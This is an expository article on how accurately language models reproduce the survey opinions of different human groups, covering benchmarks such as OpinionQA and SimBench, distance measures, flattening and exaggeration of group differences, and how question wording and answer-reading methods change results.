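# Why language models represent some human disagreements more faithfully than others

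## What it means to represent a disagreement faithfully

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Much of that text records what people believe and argue about, so a model can answer an opinion poll, and it can answer as a retired farmer or a young Democrat if told to. Social scientists, pollsters and market researchers now use models this way to try out a questionnaire before paying for interviews, or to guess at the views of people who seldom answer surveys. Within a single survey, a model may reproduce one division of opinion almost perfectly and miss another altogether.

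In an early experiment, GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, simulated the votes of strong partisans much more accurately than those of independents. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, took real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and wrote a short first-person description of each, including race, gender, age, ideology, party and churchgoing. They gave GPT-3 the descriptions and recorded which presidential candidate it rated as the speaker's more likely choice. Among strong partisans, the simulated vote matched the real one 97% of the time in each of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Among pure independents, who lean towards neither party, it matched 59%, 62% and 53% of the time in those years, respectively. Random guessing between two candidates would match about 50% of the time.

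Argyle and colleagues were still optimistic. They argued that GPT-3 contains many biases rather than one, and that a suitable description can elicit a particular group's bias. They named this property algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human groups. The totals were fairly close, with Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote at 43% in GPT-3's answers and 48% among the respondents. The result for independents did not surprise the researchers, because political scientists already knew that these voters were the most conflicted about the choice and the least interested in it.

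*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) soon gave a more sceptical answer. It introduced OpinionQA, which pairs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls with the answers of 60 US demographic groups, and compared nine models with those answers. All 60 groups resembled the American public as a whole more closely than any of the models did. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group slightly improved the match, but models that had matched some groups better than others still did. All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

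### Default opinions and portrayals

When a model is asked whether abortion should be legal, its answer expresses its default opinion, whereas its answer to how Southern Baptists would respond is a portrayal of that group. Santurkar and colleagues measured the two separately, using "representativeness" for how closely a model's default answers match those of a population and "steerability" for how well it can express a given group's view when told to.

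Language models' default answers have a well-documented political lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models and US voters on a single left–right scale, based on answers to 46 questions, and every model fell on the Democratic side. But this lean does not establish whether the same models portray Republicans well. Faithfulness depends on how well a model describes each side's views, and many people can fairly describe views they reject.

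A model's default views may influence how it portrays other people's views. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, misjudged the average view of very conservative Americans by more than that of very liberal ones. The influence of a liberal default would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of conservative writing in the training text.

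### How a model comes to give an answer

The version of GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used was a base model, trained only to predict text. The assistants most people now use have also gone through post-training, in which developers adjust a base model using example answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards. Post-training makes a model follow instructions. It also leads the model to refuse some requests, meaning that it explicitly declines to answer. Refusing a harmless request is called false refusal.

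A score for how closely a model's answers match people's may not reflect how often the model refuses to answer. Santurkar and colleagues removed the "refused" option before making this comparison, rescaled the remaining options to 100%, and reported refusal rates separately. The rates were low, down to 1–2% in some models trained on human feedback. The procedure is reasonable, but a model that put half its probability on refusing could still earn a perfect score.

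Researchers usually obtain a portrayal with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated traits. The wording varies, and the OpinionQA team tried three versions: a survey question about the trait with the answer filled in, a line of free-text autobiography, and a plain instruction to pretend. They then scored each model on whichever wording worked best for each question, so the modest gains they report from steering are, if anything, too high.

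Researchers who use a persona prompt must still decide what the model should produce. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, distinguish two tasks. In emulation, a model answers many times as individual members of a group, and the researcher counts the answers. For base models, they wrote the opening of an interview in which the participant has just stated a party or a religion, let the model continue it 100 times, and had another model sort the free-form replies into the survey's options. In estimation, they asked the model directly what percentage of the group would choose each option. Both tasks produce a response distribution, the share of people or outputs that falls on each answer. Many studies skip the repeated sampling in emulation and instead record the probability the model assigns to each answer letter as its next word, since the samples would be drawn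 from those same probabilities.

A model's description of a group often doesn't match its emulation of that group. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how heavily a coin was weighted and asked it to simulate a flip. Its next-word probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds, but it came much closer when it wrote the odds out or produced thirty flips in a row. On real survey questions, the five models they ranked made between 9% and 44% more error when writing out thirty individual answers than when stating percentages. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that, for a large fraction of questions, the answer a model stated to be a group's most common was not the one it was most likely to give. A bad emulation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about a group.

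### Measuring the distance

Suppose a question has four ordered answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and people split 40/30/20/10 across them. When a model emulates the same people, its answers split 90/10/0/0. The model gets the most common answer right, so it would pass a test that checked only that answer.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two response distributions:

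TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of people, and qᵢ the share of model outputs, choosing answer i. The differences here are 50, 20, 20 and 10 percentage points. They add up to 100, and half of that gives a distance of 0.5. In plain terms, half of the model's answers would have to move to another option.

How far they would have to move makes no difference to total variation. Santurkar and colleagues objected to it for this reason. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" and one that always picks "not at all" both score 1, the worst possible. They preferred the Wasserstein distance, which penalises probability more the further it lies from the right answer. With Pₖ and Qₖ for the running totals of the two distributions up to answer k, and K answers in all, it is:

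W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, for k from 1 to K − 1

The running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the people and 0.9, 1 and 1 for the model. The gaps of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 sum to 0.9, so answers must move an average of 0.9 steps along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. OpinionQA's score is 1 − W/(K − 1), which is 0.7 when W is 0.9 and K is 4. text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, scored about the same against American ideological groups (0.66 to 0.72). A model can therefore get a seemingly good score of 0.7 with a distribution as lopsided as this one.

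The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's. With the answers numbered 1 to 4, the standard deviation is 1.0 for people and 0.3 for the model, so the ratio is 0.3. Human entropy measures how divided people are. Its normalised form, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K, runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when the answers are evenly spread. It is 0.92 for these people, and the same formula gives 0.23 for the model's answers.

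It helps to set some rival answers beside the model's.

| Answers compared with people's 40/30/20/10 | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: 90/10/0/0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Only the most common answer: 100/0/0/0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two extremes: 90/0/0/10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| An even guess: 25/25/25/25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The two-extremes row has nearly the right spread, but half its answers are in the wrong place, so a good spread ratio does not guarantee a good distribution. The even guess contains no information about anybody, yet it beats the model on both distances. An even guess can also beat a better-informed answer on real data, not just on these invented numbers. On the surveys that Meister and colleagues used, giving only each group's true most common answer produced an average total variation distance of 0.71, compared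 with 0.36 for an even guess and 0.23 for the best model.

### Wrong centre, flattening and exaggeration

A single distance doesn't show what kind of mistake a model has made. In the worked example, the model's average answer is too low (1.1, compared with 2.0 for people), and its answers are too alike. The second error is flattening, which means portraying a group as more uniform than it is. Gong and colleagues separate these errors by reporting the differences in means and standard deviations alongside the Wasserstein distance. When GPT-4o-mini emulated respondents, its standard deviations were on average 0.42 smaller than the human ones, largely because all twenty simulated members of a group so often gave the same answer. When it estimated percentages, its standard deviations were 0.04 too large.

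Simulated survey answers can have nearly the right average but a badly wrong spread. In a preregistered test on 22 questions, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that predicted averages differed from observed ones by a median of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than the real ones did. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 empirical papers that applied simulated answers and found that 35 had checked only averages, which would not reveal this problem. When they reanalysed four datasets, the median ratio of simulated to human spread was 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 in three of them. The fourth, Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 predictions, had the most lifelike variety, with a ratio of 0.99, although GPT-3 was the oldest model in the comparison and a base model.

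Flattening hides differences within a group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) treats it as a separate fault from portraying the group wrongly, and supports the claim with studies of four models and 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. Exaggeration means portraying two groups as further apart than they are. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that every model tested exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans. On election-survey questions, the models did so even more than people's guesses did.

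The two errors tend to come together. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave persona prompts to three models and compared the answers with three US surveys. The gap between the parties was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human one, while the standard deviation within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 of the human one. The worst figures at both ends belong to GPT-6.1-Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI that the team queried in October 2026, so newer models have not simply outgrown the problem. (GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one go, unlike the other two, which may account for some of the difference.)

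Some arithmetic shows why this combination is hard to catch. If two parties of equal size have average answers one point apart, and each has a standard deviation of one, the population variance is 1.25. The gap between the parties contributes 0.25 and the spread within them contributes 1, so party explains 20% of the variance. If a model doubles the gap and halves the standard deviation within each party, those parts become 1 and 0.25. The total is still 1.25, so the overall spread ratio is a perfect 1, but party now explains 80%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found more extreme real cases. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in a model's simulated answers.

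Models often exaggerate disagreements, but not always. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked models to rate, as men and as women, how harmful various dubious claims might be. On claims about abortion, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 overstated the difference between the sexes by 1.14 points on the rating scale, while GPT-4 understated it by 0.89 and so nearly erased a real disagreement.

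### Candidate explanations

Five explanations for uneven fidelity recur in the literature. The most obvious is data prevalence. A model should know best the subjects, places and groups that appear most often in its training text, and people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any population. The second is post-training, which rewards a preferred answer and may suppress the others. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions, and that its answers showed near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden. The third is topic sensitivity, which might matter separately if developers' caution about contentious subjects carries over into the model's accounts of what other people think. The fourth is human entropy, or how much people's answers vary. A model that favours one answer will do well where people agree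 and badly where they do not. The fifth is how the model is asked, including the method (emulation or estimation) and the wording of the prompt.

GPT-3's trouble with independents rules out some explanations but not others. Post-training cannot be the cause, because GPT-3 had none. Nor can the sensitivity of the topic or the method of asking, which were the same for partisans. But independents probably write less about politics than partisans do, and as a group they are also harder to predict from a description, so this result can't separate the effect of prevalence from that of human division.

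Usually more than two factors vary together. Gong and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o-mini did better than average on questions about abortion. Abortion is among the most sensitive and most discussed topics in America, so sensitivity may do little damage, or the abundance of text may make up for it. The evidence is also indirect, since it rests on a correlation between the topic and one component of a numerical encoding of the question's wording. Meister and colleagues found models easier to steer on political and social questions than on people's taste in books, which again compares a sensitive, heavily documented subject with a mild, obscure one.

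Human entropy is partly built into the measures. A model that always gives the true most common answer has a total variation distance of one minus that answer's share. Its error is 0.05 where people split 95/5 and 0.6 where they split 40/30/20/10, although it identifies the most common answer correctly both times. Such a model will therefore seem to represent evenly divided topics badly, and a researcher who compares topics without controlling for entropy may mistake this effect for an effect of sensitivity.

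The effect of post-training is equally hard to separate from the effect of how models are questioned. In *SimBench*, a benchmark of 20 datasets on which fidelity varies widely by task, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) took next-word probabilities from base models and written percentages from post-trained ones. They did so because each kind of model does better when asked in its own way, but this means that both training and questioning differ between the models compared. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran both tasks on matched pairs of models, and which model did better generally depended on the task. They could do this only with openly released models of moderate size. The companies that build the strongest models do not publish the base versions, and OpenAI has not disclosed what text GPT-4o-mini was trained on, so researchers cannot directly measure the effect of either post-training or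 data prevalence in the most widely used systems.

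## Benchmarks: which subjects and groups models get right and wrong

Even without access to training data, researchers can ask many models the same questions and see where they make errors. Several research teams have built benchmarks to do this, each with a fixed set of questions, known human answers, and a rule for scoring how well a model reproduces those answers. Most of these benchmarks clearly rank subjects from easy to hard, but the rankings are difficult to reconcile with each other.

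### Twenty datasets on one scale

The broadest benchmark is SimBench, for which Hu and colleagues gathered 20 existing datasets covering people in more than 130 countries. Some contain ordinary survey questions. Others record choices between gambles, judgments about moral dilemmas, ratings of jokes, or answers to personality tests and general-knowledge quizzes. The team converted everything to multiple choice and combined the individual answers into a response distribution for each question. The main test has 7,167 cases, each about a dataset's participants as a whole. The model receives a short description of the participants, sometimes no more than "You are from the United States", and must predict the distribution of their answers.

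The score compares the model's total variation distance with that of an even guess:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

where P is the people's response distribution, Q the model's, and U an even split across the options. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even guess scores 0, and anything worse than an even guess is negative. Suppose again that people split 40/30/20/10. The even guess misses by 0.2. A model that predicts 45/30/15/10 misses by 0.05 and scores 75, while one that predicts 90/10/0/0 misses by 0.5 and scores −150. The formula breaks down on a question where people really do split evenly, so in practice Hu and colleagues divide by the even guess's average distance over the whole dataset.

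Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the 45 models, scoring 40.8 out of 100, which means its error was about two fifths lower than that of a guess treating every answer as equally likely. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the openly released Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family, but extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference. The newest models tested date from April 2025, so current models may well score higher, and the pattern across datasets matters more here than the absolute scores.

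The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the top five entries. Two of these are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with extra reasoning and one without.

| What people answered | Dataset | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chatbot's reply was unsafe | DICES | 75 to 80 |
| US opinion polls | OpinionQA | 59 to 67 |
| Classic trolley problems | MoralMachineClassic | 44 to 71 |
| African opinion polls | Afrobarometer | 44 to 49 |
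| European opinion polls | European Social Survey | 32 to 45 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism scale | OSPsychRWAS | 25 to 62 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | ConspiracyCorr | 16 to 33 |
| Latin American opinion polls | Latinobarómetro | 2 to 20 |
| Choices between two gambles | Choices13k | −18 to 16 |
| How funny a joke is | Jester | −25 to −8 |
| Machiavellianism test | OSPsychMACH | −33 to −9 |
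| Whom a self-driving car should spare | MoralMachine | −57 to −11 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are best at stated attitudes and self-descriptions, and worse at the choices people make. Much of the table fits this conclusion. The leading models scored about the same as an even guess on gambles and far below it on the self-driving dilemmas. But the highest scores came from a judgement task, and scores on Latinobarómetro were near the bottom of the opinion surveys, although its questions for Latin Americans are much like Afrobarometer's for Africans.

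Results also differed greatly between the two sets of moral dilemmas. Data prevalence would explain the difference, since philosophers have written about the trolley problem for decades, while few people can have written about any particular crash that kills, say, a woman, a boy and a girl. However, the classic dataset contains only three dilemmas.

The models also did badly on some traits that a well-behaved assistant would reject. The Machiavellianism test, for example, asks whether people should hide their real reasons unless revealing them is useful. Hu and colleagues group conspiracy beliefs and joke ratings with this test, report that scores were often worse than an even guess, and suspect that post-training inhibits such views. That explanation fits some of the three datasets better than others. All five leading entries scored above zero on conspiracy beliefs, and finding a joke funny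 isn't an objectionable opinion. The Machiavellianism answers came from visitors to a website, and people who seek out such a test may be unusual in ways the prompt doesn't mention. But this can't fully explain the low Machiavellianism scores, since the models scored 26 to 51 on the same site's general personality test.

GPT-4.1 is an exception on the right-wing authoritarianism scale, a questionnaire about submission to authority and hostility to outsiders. It scored 61.9, while the other four entries scored between 25 and 29. Like the others, GPT-4.1 is a post-trained assistant, so post-training does not always ruin a model's portrayal of illiberal views. However, the scale has only 22 items, and on Machiavellianism GPT-4.1 scored −15.8, which is worse than an even guess, as were the other four scores.

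Some of the low scores are partly due to how the score is calculated. If people split 52/48 between two gambles, a 50/50 guess is off by 0.02. A model that predicts 60/40 is off by 0.08, a small error by most standards, but the basic formula gives it −300. Dividing by a dataset's average reduces this effect but doesn't remove it in datasets where people split closely on most of the questions.

Hu and colleagues also ran a regression on the raw distances, holding constant the model and how divided people were. Distances were 0.10 smaller for gambles than for Afrobarometer, and 0.04 smaller for the self-driving dilemmas. Only the jokes were clearly harder than Afrobarometer, with distances 0.11 larger. The regression pools base and post-trained models, so it doesn't overturn the ranking for the best-performing models, but it suggests that the gap between attitudes and behaviour partly reflects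 how hard an even guess is to beat.

The gambles are also harder to score well on, because an average of only 17 people answered each one. When a population is evenly divided, the split among 17 of its members will differ from the true one by about 10 percentage points on average. A model that predicted the population's split exactly would still lose points because of this difference.

### What a model loses when it must portray a group

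SimBench's second test covers narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. It has 6,343 cases from five large surveys, the only ones with enough respondents to give reliable answers for each group. For each question, Hu and colleagues subtracted a model's score for the general population from its score for the group.

All five models examined did worse on groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average. The loss depended heavily on the trait that defined the group. It was largest for religious practice (9.91 points), followed by politics (4.97), religious affiliation (4.83) and income or social standing (4.51). It was smaller for education (2.55), age (1.50) and gender (1.24).

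The figures do not establish that models understand women better than churchgoers. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which groups differed, and they regard the losses as an upper bound for this reason. The choice also affects the order of the traits. For example, half the public might answer yes to a yes-or-no question, including 52% of women and 80% of weekly churchgoers. A model that predicts 50% for every group would miss women by 2 points and churchgoers by 30, even though it used no knowledge of either. Religious practice may therefore top the list because it divides people most on the selected questions. Testing whether models know less about religious people would require comparing each loss with the real difference between the group and the public.

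Even the largest of these losses is small compared with the differences between datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78 on chatbot safety and −38 on self-driving cars, a gap more than ten times the loss for religious practice. The groups tested are also each defined by a single trait. Too few respondents share any given combination of traits to test groups such as young religious women, which models may find harder to represent.

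### Religion, family and politics within one kind of survey

SimBench covers different subjects with very different tasks, while other benchmarks vary the subject within one kind of survey. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries the same questions on a theme that changes from year to year. For each of ten themes, it gives a model descriptions of 500 respondents, including their age, education and religion, and asks the model to predict each person's answers. This is harder than predicting percentages because the model must name the exact option each person chose. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 38.5% accuracy, compared with 22.1% for random guessing.

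GPT-4o was most accurate on citizenship (44.3%) and least accurate on health (35.3%). But the questions offer different numbers of options, so a random guess is right 25.9% of the time on citizenship and 18.7% on social networks. After subtracting chance, GPT-4o did best on religion (19.9 percentage points), followed by citizenship (18.4), social networks (18.0), and family and gender roles (17.6). It scored lower on health (14.1), the environment (13.9) and national identity (13.3). Meta's Llama-3.3-70B also did best on religion by this measure, and worst on the environment. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to uneven training data, but they did not measure this unevenness.

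Religion is thus the easiest subject in one benchmark and the source of the largest group loss in another. These results are compatible because the first concerns questions about religion and the second concerns religious people. A model told that someone has no religious affiliation can predict fairly well whether that person believes in God. SimBench's groups answered questions on many subjects, and the most devout may differ from other people on some of them in ways that are harder to predict.

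The evidence on regions is harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues found that models predicted answers on religion and social inequality less accurately, in general, for Africans than for Europeans, North Americans and people in Oceania. In SimBench, however, the leading models predicted African polls slightly better than European ones. Both results could occur if models get a population's percentages about right but match the wrong answers to its individual members.

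Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found no stable order in a smaller study, *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*. They took 100 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and 16 questions on gender, politics and religion. They tried three ways of asking: a plain persona prompt, a prompt to reason step by step, and their own method, CLAIMSIM. For each of a person's traits, CLAIMSIM has the model write five claims that someone with that trait might make about the question. The model then summarises where the claims agree and conflict, and uses the summaries to choose an answer.

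With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini's answers were closest to people's on gender (a Wasserstein distance of 0.56), then politics (0.63), then religion (0.70). Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the same order. Llama 4 had the reverse, with 0.53 on religion and 0.83 on gender. CLAIMSIM changed the order again, cutting GPT-4o-mini's distance on religion to 0.47 and raising its distance on politics to 0.96. Because the order depends on both the model and the prompt, these results don't support a general ranking of subjects, though some of the variation is presumably noise from the small number of people and questions.

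Yu and colleagues found that models produced differing claims for all the religion questions and 60% of the gender questions, but for only 15% of the politics questions. When asked whether a government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public places, the models argued in favour whatever the person's traits. This suggests that models can draw on a wider range of religious positions than political ones. Yet models do surprisingly well on politics in other comparisons.

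### Politics against health care and consumer habits

The clearest evidence that politics is an easy subject for models comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in simulated ones failing. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) asked 2,000 American adults questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers. They then wrote a persona for each respondent and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answer in that person's place. On 52 single-answer questions, the simulated share for each option differed from the real share by an average of 14.5 percentage points. The error was smallest for politics, at 12.1 points, and largest for health care, at 23.4.

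An earlier Verasight report had found that simulated answers about brand awareness and new products were much worse than those about politics. Morris and Leff say simulation works only if the model has information about how different groups think and people's traits predict their answers. Politics meets both conditions. GPT-5.2 was off by 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, and by 3.8 on interest in a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park. It was off by 30 points on whether people had received inadequate medical care, and by 33 on whether employers respect online degrees.

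The comparison gave politics an advantage, however, because each persona included the respondent's party, ideology and 2024 vote. A person who voted for Donald Trump is more likely than most to want to visit his theme park, and a model can infer that with little other knowledge. The personas included nothing nearly as useful for health care, such as whether the person had insurance or a chronic illness. Politics might lose much of its lead if the model were given only age, sex and region, or if the health questions came with a medical history.

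The figures are also averages per answer option, so they depend on the number of options. Total variation distance is half the sum of the errors, so an average error of 12 points means a distance of 0.12 with two options and 0.36 with six. If the health-care questions had half as many options as the political ones, the distance would be about the same for both subjects.

In Morris and Leff's study, GPT-5.2's average error across all 52 questions, which had about six options each, works out to a distance of 0.43. In SimBench's main test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.20, and guessing an equal share for every option averaged 0.34. GPT-5.2 is the newer model, but it had to emulate respondents one by one, whereas Claude estimated percentages. This difference in method may or may not explain the gap, because the questions also differed.

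### Subjects that surveys leave out

Politics may also look easy because researchers study it so much. Mao, Tao and Wang argue in *MindVote* that the standard benchmarks over-sample politics and other formal, institutional subjects, which make up a small part of what people discuss online. About 70% of the traffic on Weibo, a Chinese social network, concerns entertainment. A high score on OpinionQA is therefore little evidence of how well a model understands games, music or cooking.

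The paper's own benchmark consists of polls that users posted on Weibo and on Reddit, an American discussion site. It has 1,959 original polls and a translation of each. Entertainment accounts for 23% of them and politics for 7%. Scores are based on Wasserstein distance. A perfect match with the poll results scores 1, and predicting an equal split among the answers scores 0.70. The average score across 15 models was 0.86 for both social issues and lifestyle, 0.84 for both careers and entertainment, and 0.83 for technology.

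Models again do best on public affairs, but only slightly. The gap between the best and worst subjects is 0.03, about a fifth of the average model's lead over an even guess, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores almost the same on entertainment (0.90) as on social issues (0.91). Two of the selection rules may have narrowed the gap. A filter for toxic language also removed highly controversial subjects, so the remaining social issues are the less controversial ones. Mao and colleagues also kept only polls whose options have a natural order, such as "very easy" to "very hard", which excludes choices between kinds of music or film, what people usually mean by taste. Models had trouble with taste in books in Meister and colleagues' tests and with jokes in SimBench, so personal taste may be harder for them than the MindVote averages suggest.

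Western models were better at predicting how Reddit users voted in the polls, and Chinese models were better at predicting how Weibo users voted. Translating the polls made little difference, so the advantage seems to come from knowing about the users rather than their language.

### Whether the rankings agree

| Benchmark | What the model had to reproduce | Easiest subject | Hardest subject |
|---|---|---|---|
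| Hu and colleagues, five leading entries | A population's percentages | Safety of chatbot replies | Self-driving dilemmas |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o, above chance | One person's exact answer | Religion | National identity |
| Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | Individuals' answers, then totals | Gender | Religion |
| Morris and Leff, GPT-5.2 | Individuals' answers, then totals | Politics | Health care |
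| Mao and colleagues, average of 15 models | Percentages in an online poll | Social issues | Technology |

The benchmarks agree only a little about which subjects models get right. American public affairs rank at or near the top in every benchmark that compares them with something quite different, such as gambles, medical experiences or gadgets. Models do poorly on health in both benchmarks that include it. But in SocioBench the role of government ranks only sixth of ten, and religion is first in one row of the table and last in another. No benchmark supports the idea that sensitive subjects are hard. Models often do well on religion, family and protests against racism, while GPT-5.2 was off by 27 points on a question about customer service, a subject few people would find offensive.

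These comparisons disagree, which is unsurprising because questions on different subjects also differ in other ways. The most important difference is human entropy, or how divided people's answers are, since a model that favours the most common answer matches people less well where they are more divided. Wang and colleagues' random-guess figures correct for the number of options but not for human entropy. Of these comparisons, only Hu and colleagues' regression holds human entropy constant, and it ranks the subjects differently from their scores.

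Answer format matters too. Morris and Leff dropped the questions that let people tick several boxes, because GPT-5.2 tended to pick only one or two obvious options. It never chose 24 of the 77 options in these questions, including four that had each drawn more than 30% of real respondents. Any subject that pollsters usually cover this way, such as which products people own, would look difficult for this reason alone.

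The age of the data also varies. SocioBench's family questions date from 2012 and its health questions from 2021. A model that describes present-day opinion on working mothers may be marked wrong because the survey answers are from 2012. SimBench's prompts give the year for some surveys but not for OpinionQA. But old data may also have leaked into training text, which would help the model. Hu and colleagues think this probably matters little, because archives store most of the answers in specialised file formats and even the best scores on OpinionQA fall well short of 100. Verasight's first report put the error on frequently asked political questions at about 4 points, while the newly submitted questions produced an error of 12.1. The model may have seen polls on the familiar questions in training, or the new ones may be harder.

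Errors also vary widely between questions on the same subject. Those on Morris and Leff's individual questions ran from 2.5 to 33 points, a much wider gap than the one between the averages for politics and health care. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, warn that a single average can hide rare but serious failures. They propose instead reporting a curve that shows the error a model will stay below on half of all questions, on 90%, and so on, with an allowance for questions that few people answered. For someone who plans to ask a model one new question, the high-error end of that curve is more useful than the subject's average.

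Finally, all these benchmarks score each question separately. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, checked whether simulated groups that score high on one question also score high on the same other questions as the real groups. They used 193 items from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including liberals, conservatives, Germans and older people. Persona prompts brought Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, closer to the answers of nine of the ten groups, though the improvement varied substantially by subject. But the correlations between its answers to different questions hardly resembled the human ones, matching them at only 0.16, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human sample. A version trained on Reddit posts by members of each group came closer still on single questions but matched the human correlations even less, at 0.09.

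## Prompt experiments: how the wording of a question changes the result

Part of the unevenness in benchmark scores comes from how researchers present questions to models. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, which doesn't change a question's meaning, two Claude models changed about 10% of their answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Repeating an identical prompt changed only 1% to 3%. On the World Values Survey, the reversal changed 14% of the larger model's answers and 23% of the smaller one's. When Williams and colleagues reversed the answer scale for the small model Phi-3, its average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark that uses only one order therefore measures a model's bias toward certain answer positions as well as how it represents the group.

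### Three ways to read an opinion

The quickest way to measure a model's opinion on a multiple-choice question is to look at the probabilities for the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. A researcher rescales the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" to total 100% and gets a full response distribution from one query. This method assumes that the model would begin its answer with a letter. An assistant might begin with "Sure" instead, and then the letters' probabilities describe an answer it would rarely give.

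The other two ways are to count repeated written answers and to ask for percentages. Written answers show what a user would see, but the count is noisy when there are few of them. Stated percentages may not match how the model answers when it emulates the same group, and some models can't produce usable percentages. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for percentages on the World Values Survey, 85% of its outputs were invalid.

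In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared first-token probabilities, then the usual measure of a model's answer, with the answers models wrote out. They asked six assistants 414 OpinionQA questions ten times each, shuffling the options, and trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies to identify the written choice. The most probable letter differed from the written answer 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% of the time for the largest. Refusals explained only part of the mismatch.

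Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six. Showing them an example of the format could increase it. The example ended with "Answer: C", and the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction. These models are now obsolete, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. But many older findings about post-trained models' opinions, including those from OpinionQA, rely on first-token probabilities.

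Meister and colleagues compared the methods on the same groups and questions. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers for three of the models they tested. Guessing an equal share for every answer option scored 0.36.

| How they read the distribution | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| First-token probabilities, rescaled | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
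| Thirty written answers in a row | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Stated percentages | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 is the worst of the three models when measured by first-token probabilities and the best when measured by stated percentages, so the choice of method can reverse a ranking of models. Rescaling, which makes extreme probabilities less extreme without changing their order, halved GPT-4's error but barely helped Llama 3. The improvement in GPT-4 suggests that its probabilities contained useful information but were far too confident.

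The gap between written answers and stated percentages is partly due to chance. Thirty answers drawn at random from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Even a model that sampled perfectly from its own stated percentages would therefore usually score worse on the written answers.

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) simulated individual voters and found that stated percentages also did well. They tested eight methods on ten open models and four political surveys from the US and Germany, producing 32 million answers. Compared with first-token probabilities, stated percentages cut the distance from real subgroups by about 0.30 for the 2025 German election, but by only 0.03 for the 2016 US election, which was not statistically significant. Having the model pick one option from a fixed list was usually better for predicting each individual's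 answers. Reasoning before answering didn't consistently help.

The advantage of asking for percentages may depend on a model's training. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark of behavioural science tasks, models were generally more accurate when they stated percentages than when they simulated individuals. The main exceptions were models trained on behavioural data. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when it simulated individuals and last when it stated percentages.

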